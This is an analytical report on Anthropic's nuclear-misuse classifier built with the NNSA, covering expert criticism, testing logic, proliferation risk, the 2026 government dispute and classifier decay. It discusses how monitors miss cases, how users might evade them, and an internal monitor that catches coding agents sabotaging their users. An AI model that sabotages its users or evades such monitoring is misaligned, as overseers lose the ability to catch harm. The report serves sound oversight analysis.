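The main objection is that companies that already take the risk seriously are the most likely to adopt a voluntary standard. The Forum admits only companies with a track record of safety, so a careless developer can't join. Chinese developers are also unlikely to receive anything through the Forum. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from American models.

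How much these gaps matter depends on the user. Suppose the companies that adopt the standard handle 90 percent of all nuclear conversations with AI models and monitor every one they handle. Someone who picks a model without thinking about monitoring has a 90 percent chance of picking a monitored one. Someone who knows about the standard can choose a model it doesn't cover, but will get worse help if that model is less capable. A standard that covers only the leading companies is therefore worth having while their models are clearly better at the relevant work, but it loses much of its value against careful adversaries once an open-weight model is good enough.

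Three of the Forum's members are now planning a separate standards body. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would be modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are undecided. It could require members to monitor for nuclear misuse, which the Forum's agreement does not require. But it would still need help from the NNSA, or others with the same clearances, to check whether members' classifiers worked.

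## October 2025: the dispute over whether the classifier was needed

On 20 October 2025, two months after the announcement, Gault (2025) asked in the Wired article *Anthropic Has a Plan* whether the classifier would really keep Claude from helping someone build a bomb. The article included the objection that Claude may have no nuclear secrets to give away, a more basic problem than any doubt about test scores.

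The objection came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a short notice of the Wired article, she called Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theater, a term for measures that look protective but protect nobody. Her argument has four steps:

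1. A language model is only as good as its training data.
2. Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, so it has none to reveal.
3. If the NNSA's testers got nothing dangerous out of Claude, that doesn't show they asked the right questions.
4. A list of risk indicators based on such tests is therefore inadequate.

Oliver Stephenson works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. He thought the concern was worth taking seriously because a model might combine scattered public papers into something that none of them contains. But he wanted Anthropic to state its risk model, meaning who might misuse Claude, what they would ask for, and how much difference the answer would make.

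Anthropic replied that it builds safeguards for future risks as well as present ones. The NNSA told Wired that its expertise in nuclear and radiological security put it in a good position to help with such tools. That is true, but Khlaaf questioned what anyone could learn from the tests, regardless of who ran them.

Her conclusion depends on three claims: that Claude holds no classified data, that it can't rebuild sensitive knowledge from public sources, and that the NNSA's list is based only on what Claude revealed. The public record supports the first claim fairly well but gives little support to the other two.

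### What a blank test result shows

Khlaaf is right about the logic of testing. Suppose the testers' questions are either thorough or patchy, and Claude knows nothing dangerous. Then

P(no dangerous answer | thorough questions) = P(no dangerous answer | patchy questions) = 1

If Claude knows nothing dangerous, the result will be blank whether the testers' questions are thorough or patchy, so it can't show them which kind they have. If Claude does know something dangerous, the result gives them some evidence. For example, if thorough questions would uncover the knowledge 90 percent of the time and patchy ones 30 percent (both figures are invented), a blank result would be seven times as likely with patchy questions, and the testers should suspect that they had missed something.

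A few months earlier, Khlaaf and West (2025) had criticized AI red-teaming more broadly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. AI developers use "red-teaming" to mean probing a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and West argue that this can't establish safety, because nobody has specified the setting in which the harm would occur, and that the resulting safeguards are brittle.

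The NNSA's tests were less vague than most because the testers knew the secrets they were checking for. But the results are secret, so nobody outside the project knows whether the tests found nothing. Khlaaf's third step may describe what happened, or the testers may have found things that worried them.

### Does Claude hold classified data?

Claude probably has not learned classified nuclear information. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained it on classified documents, and Anthropic says the NNSA had to keep certain information classified throughout the project. Running Claude in a Top Secret cloud would not have taught it secrets either, because a model's weights don't change when it answers questions.

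Because Restricted Data is "born secret" (classified from the moment it is created), some of it may be on the public web without a label. It is therefore safe to say that Anthropic did not train Claude on classified documents, but only someone with a clearance could check the claim that Claude contains no Restricted Data.

Even if Claude contains no classified information, the classifier still has a use. A weapons program needs plenty of unclassified help, such as help buying export-controlled equipment under a false description. The NNSA's list is supposed to identify conversations about weapons development, and such conversations don't require classified information.

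### Can a model rebuild sensitive knowledge from public sources?

Khlaaf and Stephenson disagree most directly on the open question of whether a model can piece together sensitive nuclear weapons information from public sources. Howard Morland did something similar for the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and Zhang and Henderson think a model's output could become Restricted Data in the same way.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the neural networks behind today's models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". If this means that a model can't reach a result missing from its training data, the claim no longer holds. By late 2026, AI models had solved famous open problems in mathematics whose solutions were not in any training set.

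The sentence offers no reassurance even if it is read more narrowly, to mean that each step resembles steps the model has seen and only the combination is new. That may be true of those proofs, but Stephenson was worried about exactly such new combinations of familiar steps.

*Mind the Gap* also contains an argument that supports the opposite view. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that commercial models may gain military capabilities from data they already contain, especially personal data that companies gathered for purposes such as advertising and that could help an army find targets. If harmless personal details can add up to a targeting capability, harmless physics papers might also add up to something sensitive.

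Still, success in mathematics is an imperfect guide to weapons work. A computer can often check a model's proof, so failed attempts can be thrown away. Someone designing a weapon from public papers can't check the result that way, because the measurements that would settle it are secret or don't exist. Without feedback, small error rates compound. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is about 82 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a modest gain in reliability could remove much of the protection that errors now provide.

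The abilities of models in late 2026 disprove the general claim that models can't go beyond their training data, but they don't show that Claude can reconstruct a weapons secret. The NNSA could check this by comparing Claude's answers with the secrets themselves. If it has done so with recent models, the result is not public.

### Where the NNSA's list came from

The NNSA probably drew on more than Claude's red-teaming responses when it made the list. Axios wrote that the agency developed the list during a year of red-teaming, and Anthropic wrote only that the red-teaming "informed" it. Neither said that the NNSA used nothing else. The agency's experts already knew which subjects are sensitive, and the Energy Department has separately compiled lists of subjects and words that point to Restricted Data.

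More likely, the experts supplied the subject matter and the tests showed them how it comes up in conversation. Even when a model contains no secret information and gives no dangerous answers, a tester can learn how a worrying line of questioning develops, which harmless topics are close to it, and how a request changes after a refusal.

Khlaaf's explanation is probably wrong, but she may still be right that the list is inadequate, because the NNSA had to leave classified details out of it.

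### Building for risks that may come

In its reply about future risks, Anthropic partly concedes that the classifier may have little to catch today. Building it early was still reasonable, because it took months to make, after a year of tests. A company that waited for the first dangerous model would have to either release that model unmonitored or hold it back until a classifier was ready.

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. *Mind the Gap* calls the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "hypothetical" and says it has drawn attention away from military uses of AI that already endanger civilians.

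Calling the risk "hypothetical" is now too strong for biology. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that the company had stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic has published no comparable nuclear case. The biological case is some evidence that people bring weapons-related work to Claude, but someone trying to build a nuclear weapon faces different obstacles.

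Claims about future danger are also hard to test. If the classifier catches nobody, Anthropic can say that the danger hasn't arrived yet, or that the few people who tried went elsewhere. In September 2026, Khlaaf said of scientific claims that "you need to be able to prove or disprove them". She was speaking about AI risk generally, in a remark the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage. Outsiders can't apply this standard to either Khlaaf's claim about Claude or Anthropic's, because the test results that could disprove them are secret.

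A stated risk model would help, because people could at least argue about its parts. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable, mostly about AI in nuclear command systems, for more than 60 people from government, industry and research. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports a conclusion close to Stephenson's, that debate becomes unproductive when people treat "AI" as one thing and all weapons of mass destruction as interchangeable.

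### Is information the real obstacle?

A risk model for the nuclear classifier would have to account for fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. What a chatbot tells someone hardly matters if they can't get any. In an essay for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the Manhattan Project's own scientists knew there was no single "secret" they could keep to stop other countries from building a bomb. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on the material instead. Panda adds that parts of weapon design are complex, but there was never much reason to expect a determined state to fail.

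According to a Frontier Model Forum study, experts in biology and chemistry can often name a piece of knowledge that is dangerous in itself. This is harder in nuclear security, because the danger depends on getting past the guards, walls and computer systems that protect the material. The Forum therefore suggested putting the security of nuclear sites ahead of restrictions on models.

The main reply is that producing fissile material also takes knowledge. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a weapon and make the material for it. They are especially concerned about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people normally pick up by doing the work. They also argue that nobody has to build a model for this purpose, because companies want models that are good at all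 of science and engineering, including the parts that matter for weapons.

Allison and Herzog describe the result as a race between hiding and detecting a weapons program. They define a Relative Advantage Index for each year t:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a state's ability to hide a nuclear program, and D is everyone else's ability to detect one. The index is P minus D. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which reflects a consensus that detection is well ahead. P is expected to grow fast and then level off as commercial AI improves. D tends to jump after a crisis, as it did when inspectors got broader powers after Iraq's secret program was discovered in 1991.

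The outcome depends heavily on where the S-curve levels off. Suppose, to invent some figures, that P has a ceiling of 100 and follows

P(t) = 100 / (1 + 4e^(−0.5t))

P then catches up with D after about 2.8 years. If D jumps by 20 in the second year, P takes about 4.5 years. If the ceiling is 40 instead of 100, P never catches up. Nobody knows the ceiling, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organize the argument, not as a forecast.

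Allison and Herzog also discuss a skeptic, Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to use new technologies in their nuclear programs. Complexity, weak institutions and a lack of tacit knowledge slowed the adoption of earlier ones. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is already so common in business that most states will have people who can use it, and compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations. The comparison is not very convincing, because nobody can practice with plutonium the way hobbyists practice with cheap drones, crashing many of them as they learn.

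How much any of this matters for the classifier depends on who is asking. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Who | Main obstacle | What a chatbot might add | Would the classifier help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone amateur | Getting fissile material | Very little | It would often flag them, but they are unlikely to succeed anyway |
| An armed group that has stolen material | Turning it into a weapon | Possibly a lot | Yes, if the group uses Claude |
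| A state with a secret program | Making material unnoticed | Expertise and time | Only if the state uses Claude instead of a model on its own computers |

Allison and Herzog are concerned with the last row, where the classifier is weakest because a state can run an open-weight model privately. Their paper therefore supports worrying about AI and proliferation more than it supports this safeguard. The case for the classifier is strongest for the armed group, a rare but very dangerous possibility. Material is no longer an obstacle for that group, so withholding information matters more.

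### Trusting people nobody can see

Someone who accepts the need for a classifier may still object to how its makers decided what it should flag. The public can't read the NNSA's list of indicators, so a historian whose question triggers a flag can't find out which indicator was responsible or argue that it is too broad.

Khlaaf and West see this as part of a larger pattern. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society's decision-makers should decide how much of it is acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now do both, and that corporate secrecy combined with military classification makes this worse. They are writing about military AI, but the nuclear classifier is also subject to both kinds of secrecy.

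Engineers in other fields have standards to meet. Khlaaf and West cite safety integrity levels, a four-level scale for protective systems. A system at the lowest level works 90 to 99 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest works more than 99.99 percent. With a detection rate of 94.8 percent, the classifier would be at the lowest level, cutting unnoticed cases by a factor of about 19. The comparison is rough, because the scale doesn't account for people who try to evade the system, and the classifier is only one of several protections on Claude. No public body has said which level a nuclear monitor should reach, or how many innocent users it may flag.

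One reply is that a published list would tell people what to avoid saying. Somebody also has to decide which nuclear conversations are concerning, and an AI company without experts who hold security clearances would do this worse. The Forum's study adds that nuclear experts can tell developers about credible dangers without revealing the details.

This reply justifies keeping only the indicators secret. Anthropic could publish how often the classifier flags students or journalists without revealing the indicators. People with security clearances who work for neither the NNSA nor Anthropic, such as congressional staff, could read the list and report whether it is reasonable. A bad indicator also does less harm while the classifier only monitors conversations, because a wrongly flagged user loses some privacy but still gets an answer.

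### What Anthropic gains from the partnership

The Wired article also raised the concern that a private company was gaining too much access to sensitive government information. Anthropic seems to have received little such information in this project, since the NNSA did not share its classified information.

The partnership brought Anthropic other advantages. Axios described its purpose as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, so testing Claude for dangers also helped prepare it for government customers. Six days after announcing the classifier, Anthropic (2025) introduced an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior officials, including former leaders of the Energy Department. Its role was to help the company find national security uses for its models and deepen its partnerships with the government. This is ordinary behavior for a company that wants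 government contracts, but it means Anthropic had a commercial reason to get along with the agency that was judging its model. The AI Now Institute sees a similar problem in civilian nuclear power, where AI labs invest in the companies that will power their data centers.

Secrets are most likely to leak when the government uses AI on its own weapons data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* gives the example of modeling how warheads age, where an insecure model could leak technical data. *Mind the Gap* explains one way this could happen: attackers can sometimes recover a model's training data just by studying its answers. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that military AI systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models. The classifier project broadly did this, since the NNSA kept the secrets while Anthropic did the monitoring.

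That separation makes it hard to satisfy both of the main complaints about the classifier. If the list is inadequate because it leaves out secret knowledge, fixing it means giving Anthropic more of that knowledge, which is what people worried about Anthropic's access least want. The NNSA could train a better classifier itself on classified examples, but it could not safely let Anthropic run it on public traffic, because the classifier might reveal classified information from its training.

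## 2026: the break with the federal government and the standing of the classifier

At the start of 2026 Anthropic depended on the NNSA to find out whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. The card lists ten kinds of biological evaluation, from multiple-choice virology questions to trials comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't.

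In the card, Anthropic also assessed whether Opus 4.6 could substantially help a moderately resourced state program make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It concluded that the model could not, but warned that such conclusions were getting harder to reach with confidence. Anthropic had its own trials for biology, but for nuclear weapons it had little beyond the high-level metrics and guidance that the NNSA shared, and nothing to replace them with if the agency stopped testing. Later that month, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

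### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the two sides then disagreed over its terms in a dispute that did not involve the classifier. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the dispute reached a critical point over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile launched at the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

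Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. About an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that agencies must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. He added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

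### The pause at the NNSA

A week later, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Government records from the lawsuit that followed show that the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it was funding if that work used Anthropic's AI. It also sent Anthropic stop-work orders, which require a contractor to suspend work under a contract.

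It is unclear which contracts the orders covered. The Energy Department also used Claude as an ordinary research tool, for example at Lawrence Livermore, and the orders may have been about that use. But NNSA experts who question Claude about weapons are also using Anthropic's AI in work the agency pays for. Read literally, the instruction to pause would have stopped the red-teaming and any further checking of the classifier's labels.

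The pause would not have stopped the classifier, which Anthropic ran on its own traffic. It cut Anthropic off from the agency's experts, but the company could still use what those experts had already provided.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the directive while the case continued. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from enforcing the directive or any measure they had taken in response to it. This would include the NNSA's pause if the agency imposed it because of the directive.

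The injunction took effect on 2 April. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had sent its senior leaders a memorandum about it and that other agencies had given copies to their staff. The Energy Department put the order on its website. On 3 April the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, said it was restoring Anthropic's products, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

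Lin's order stopped agencies from obeying the directive, but it did not require them to work with Anthropic. She wrote that they could still do anything that would have been lawful on 27 February. The NNSA could therefore let a project lapse because it lacked money or staff, or wait a long time before resuming one. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the agency was doing so to obey the President.

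Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, six months after Trump's post, when the phase-out would have ended. The injunction had already made that deadline unenforceable. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that she found the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech. She also found that several agencies, including the Energy Department, had unlawfully cut ties with Anthropic.

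In that case, the government argued that Anthropic needed no further protection, partly because it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin replied that the company had kept them because of her injunction. This suggests that any contract with the NNSA still existed in the summer of 2026, although the argument was about federal contracts in general. Even if such a contract did exist, little work may have been done under it for months.

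The Pentagon's label had a different outcome because the department had issued two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Lin struck down one. A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on defense contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

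The NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the September ruling does not bar it from testing Claude. The ruling may still cause problems at the weapons laboratories, which also work for the Pentagon. They would have to keep Claude out of that work, and cautious managers might find it simpler not to use Claude at all.

By December 2026, the NNSA was legally free to work with Anthropic, but whether it was doing so was unclear. The agency does not appear to have announced how its review ended, whether the red-teaming resumed, or whether another company took Anthropic's place.

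On a page about the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for using AI in science, Anthropic lists the classifier among "past projects" with the department. Anthropic probably wrote the page before the break, since it also says there that it hopes to expand "existing arrangements" with the department. "Past" may therefore mean only that the two sides had finished building the classifier, not that their partnership had ended.

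### The June order on testing before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that could lead the NNSA to resume testing Claude through a different process. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers let federal officials check their most capable models for national security dangers up to a month before release.

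Nuclear weapons are an obvious subject for such vetting, and the NNSA is the natural agency to do it, but it is unclear whether the NNSA has a role in the framework. If it does, every participating developer could get the kind of nuclear testing that Anthropic arranged for itself in 2024, and that testing would depend less on the government's relations with any one company.

The October 2024 memorandum had also allowed about a month, giving the Energy Department 30 days from receiving a model to finish an initial evaluation. In late 2025, however, the NNSA was still seeking to fix equipment that was too limited for rapid evaluation. A month may be enough to run a prepared set of questions and compare the score with the previous model's, but it is a short time for the kind of patient questioning that informed the risk indicators, which took experts about a year.

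Testing before release would also not be enough to maintain the classifier. It could show that a new model gives more dangerous help than the last one, which would be a good reason to monitor more of its traffic. But it would not by itself add an indicator to the list or check whether Anthropic had labeled a user's question correctly. Those tasks need a continuing exchange between the two sides, like the one in 2025.

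Ten days after signing the order, the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and it restored them on 1 July. After seeing this, a developer might volunteer its models for nuclear-risk testing to stay on good terms with the government, but it might also hesitate to submit a new model if a bad result could lead to a ban.

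The dispute did not end all sensitive work between the two sides. A US official told the Associated Press in June that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, and the AP reported that Anthropic and US agencies had recently cooperated on such tests. If they could do that during a lawsuit, nuclear red-teaming was presumably possible too. However, the government urgently wanted the cybersecurity tests because they showed where its own systems were weak, whereas nuclear red-teaming mostly protects against other people's use of the model.

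### Why nuclear weapons are not a priority threat

While its access to the NNSA was in doubt, Anthropic was also changing how it ranks dangers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments about assessing catastrophic risks and protecting against them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is the first under the policy's third version. It assesses four threats:

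- individuals or small groups making known chemical or biological weapons,
- better-resourced groups making new ones,
- AI models sabotaging the organizations that use them, and
- automated research that speeds up technology enough to upset the balance of power.

Nuclear weapons are missing from the list. Anthropic says it would rather concentrate on a few threats. It looks for ones that are likely, could do great damage, and involve AI clearly adding to the danger from other technologies. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would come with little warning, which makes prevention more important.

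The first criterion sometimes involves a rough calculation of expected damages, which add up the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability:

expected damages = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a harm and h is its size. In an invented example, one kind of attack would kill a million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, while another would kill 100,000 and has a one in 100,000 chance. The expected deaths are 100 a year for the first and one a year for the second, so a horrifying threat can fall far down the ranking if it is improbable enough.

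On these criteria, nuclear weapons plausibly rank below biological ones. A nuclear weapon could do immense damage, but an amateur is very unlikely to build one because fissile material is so hard to get. How much a chatbot would help is also disputed. No group outside a government has ever built a nuclear weapon, whereas the Aum Shinrikyo cult made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A nuclear program also tends to give more warning because it needs equipment and materials that governments already monitor.

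The ranking is harder to justify for a group that has stolen fissile material, or for a state that wants help making it, because past failures by amateurs are a poor guide to either. Anthropic does take well-resourced and expert groups seriously in other fields, since its second threat, new chemical and biological weapons, includes them.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but Anthropic writes that its Usage Policy and other research address many concerns outside the report. It also says that it deals separately with legal requirements such as California's law on frontier AI, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making a nuclear weapon.

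Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, each reviewing its safeguards against the four priority threats. For chemical and biological weapons, these safeguards include classifiers that block answers in real time, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and checks on users who get exemptions. Nuclear risk is not one of the four threats, so the policy gives Anthropic no regular occasion to report how well the nuclear classifier works.

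The contents list of the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear entry, although the February card had one. Little can be inferred from this. The contents list would not show a paragraph under a broader heading, and the entry may have disappeared only because Anthropic reorganized its cards around the priority threats. The February entry also contained no test results, so removing it would have taken away little information about how dangerous the model was.

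### Signs that the monitoring continues

Anthropic still forbids using Claude to develop nuclear weapons, so it needs some way to detect violations. In July 2026 it was hiring for work on nuclear and chemical harm, which shows that it expected to have such work to do, but not that the work would involve the 2025 classifier. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report has no nuclear section, but because the report is selective, the omission is little evidence of whether the classifier was still in use.

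Anthropic also had no obvious reason to switch the classifier off. Running it on part of the traffic costs little compared with running Claude, and an embarrassing nuclear case during a dispute over national security would have badly damaged the company. The classifier was probably still running in late 2026, in its original form or a later one.

The NNSA controls the list of risk indicators, and the terms on which Anthropic holds it are not public. If the agency could demand the list back, the effect would depend on how Anthropic built the classifier. If the classifier works from a prompt, Anthropic might have to delete the indicators from its instructions. A fine-tuned classifier has no such text, but the agency could object that its weights still reflect controlled information. Nothing suggests that the NNSA has made such a demand.

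### What Anthropic can do without the NNSA

A lasting break would affect some of the work much more than the rest. This table gives a rough division.

| Task | Does it need the NNSA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running the classifier and reviewing flags | No | Both use Anthropic's own systems and staff |
| Correcting false alarms about news or coursework | Rarely | Staff can usually recognize a harmless question |
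| Moving the classifier to a newer Claude model | No | Staff can check that the new version reproduces the old labels |
| Judging a question about buying specialized equipment | Sometimes | Export-control lists are public, and outside experts know them |
| Judging a question about weapon design | Yes | The deciding facts may be classified |
| Adding indicators for a danger the list omits | Usually | Someone has to know about the danger |
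| Testing whether a new model can work out a secret | Yes | The tester has to know the secret |

Anthropic already maintains a similar monitor without depending on a government agency for its rules. The Risk Report describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that write code for its employees. For more than 90 percent of employees, a Claude model checks at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands for signs that the agents are working against their users. The model flags about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removes common kinds of false alarm, a tool summarizes the remaining cases, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

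Anthropic tested the first of these steps on several sets of cases. The monitor caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and 98 percent of 46 written by other outside researchers. These tests didn't measure performance on nuclear conversations, but they show that Anthropic can build this kind of system, get test cases from outside, and publish how many there were.

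Anthropic's engineers know what sabotaged code looks like, so they can invent new attacks and mark the monitor's answers themselves, but they lack the expertise to do this for weapon design. Retired weapons designers have it, but they must still keep the secrets they know. Academic physicists and arms control specialists could cover much of the rest, such as enrichment, smuggling and the purchase of controlled equipment. If the NNSA never came back, recruiting such people would be the best available substitute, and their judgments would be easier to discuss openly than the agency's.

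### How a classifier ages

Without updates, a classifier gets worse as the conversations it screens change. News and vocabulary shift, as with the false alarms about the Middle East. A new way of making a part or enriching uranium could give people new things to ask about. People trying to escape notice may also learn which phrasings to avoid.

The models change too. The NNSA drew up its indicators after testing Claude 3 Sonnet and models of about that age. A question that was harmless in 2024, because Claude could only answer it badly, may be dangerous when a later model can answer it well. People also use the models differently. In the February system card, Anthropic wrote that in its work on these weapons it mainly studies help with long, multi-step tasks rather than single questions and answers. Someone might now give Claude a folder of files and several hours of engineering work without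 ever typing a suspicious question. A classifier tested on short written prompts could easily miss such a case.

A simple calculation shows how the decline could stay hidden. Let d be the detection rate for the kinds of conversation that the indicators cover, and c the share of all concerning conversations that are of those kinds. If the classifier misses everything else, then

true detection rate = d × c

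Suppose c starts at 100 percent and falls by a tenth each year (an invented figure) as people find new things to ask about, while d stays at the 94.8 percent Anthropic measured in 2025.

| Years without new indicators | Share of concerning conversations covered | True detection rate | Score on the 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 90% | 85.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 76.8% | 94.8% |
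| 3 | 73% | 69.1% | 94.8% |

Anthropic could repeat its old test every year and see no change, because the old prompts contain only the old dangers. Even if a better underlying model raised the classifier's d to 99 percent, the true rate after three years would be only about 72 percent.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. A capable model given a list of indicators can often recognize something similar to an item on the list, so it would catch some of the new cases. Claude has also improved a great deal since 2025, and a prompted classifier could benefit as soon as Anthropic changed the underlying model. But the most important uncovered cases are those in which nothing looks suspicious to someone without a clearance, and a better model with the same list would have little information to help it recognize them.

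Reviewers can also see and correct the mistake when the classifier flags a harmless conversation, but usually nobody finds out when it misses a dangerous one. If Anthropic maintained the classifier alone, nearly all the corrections would therefore come from false alarms, and each would tend to make it flag a little less. After a few years, students and journalists might rarely trigger it, and reviewers could take the drop in flags as a sign of success while more dangerous conversations went unflagged. New examples from the NNSA would counteract this, because they would include requests that the classifier should catch but doesn't.
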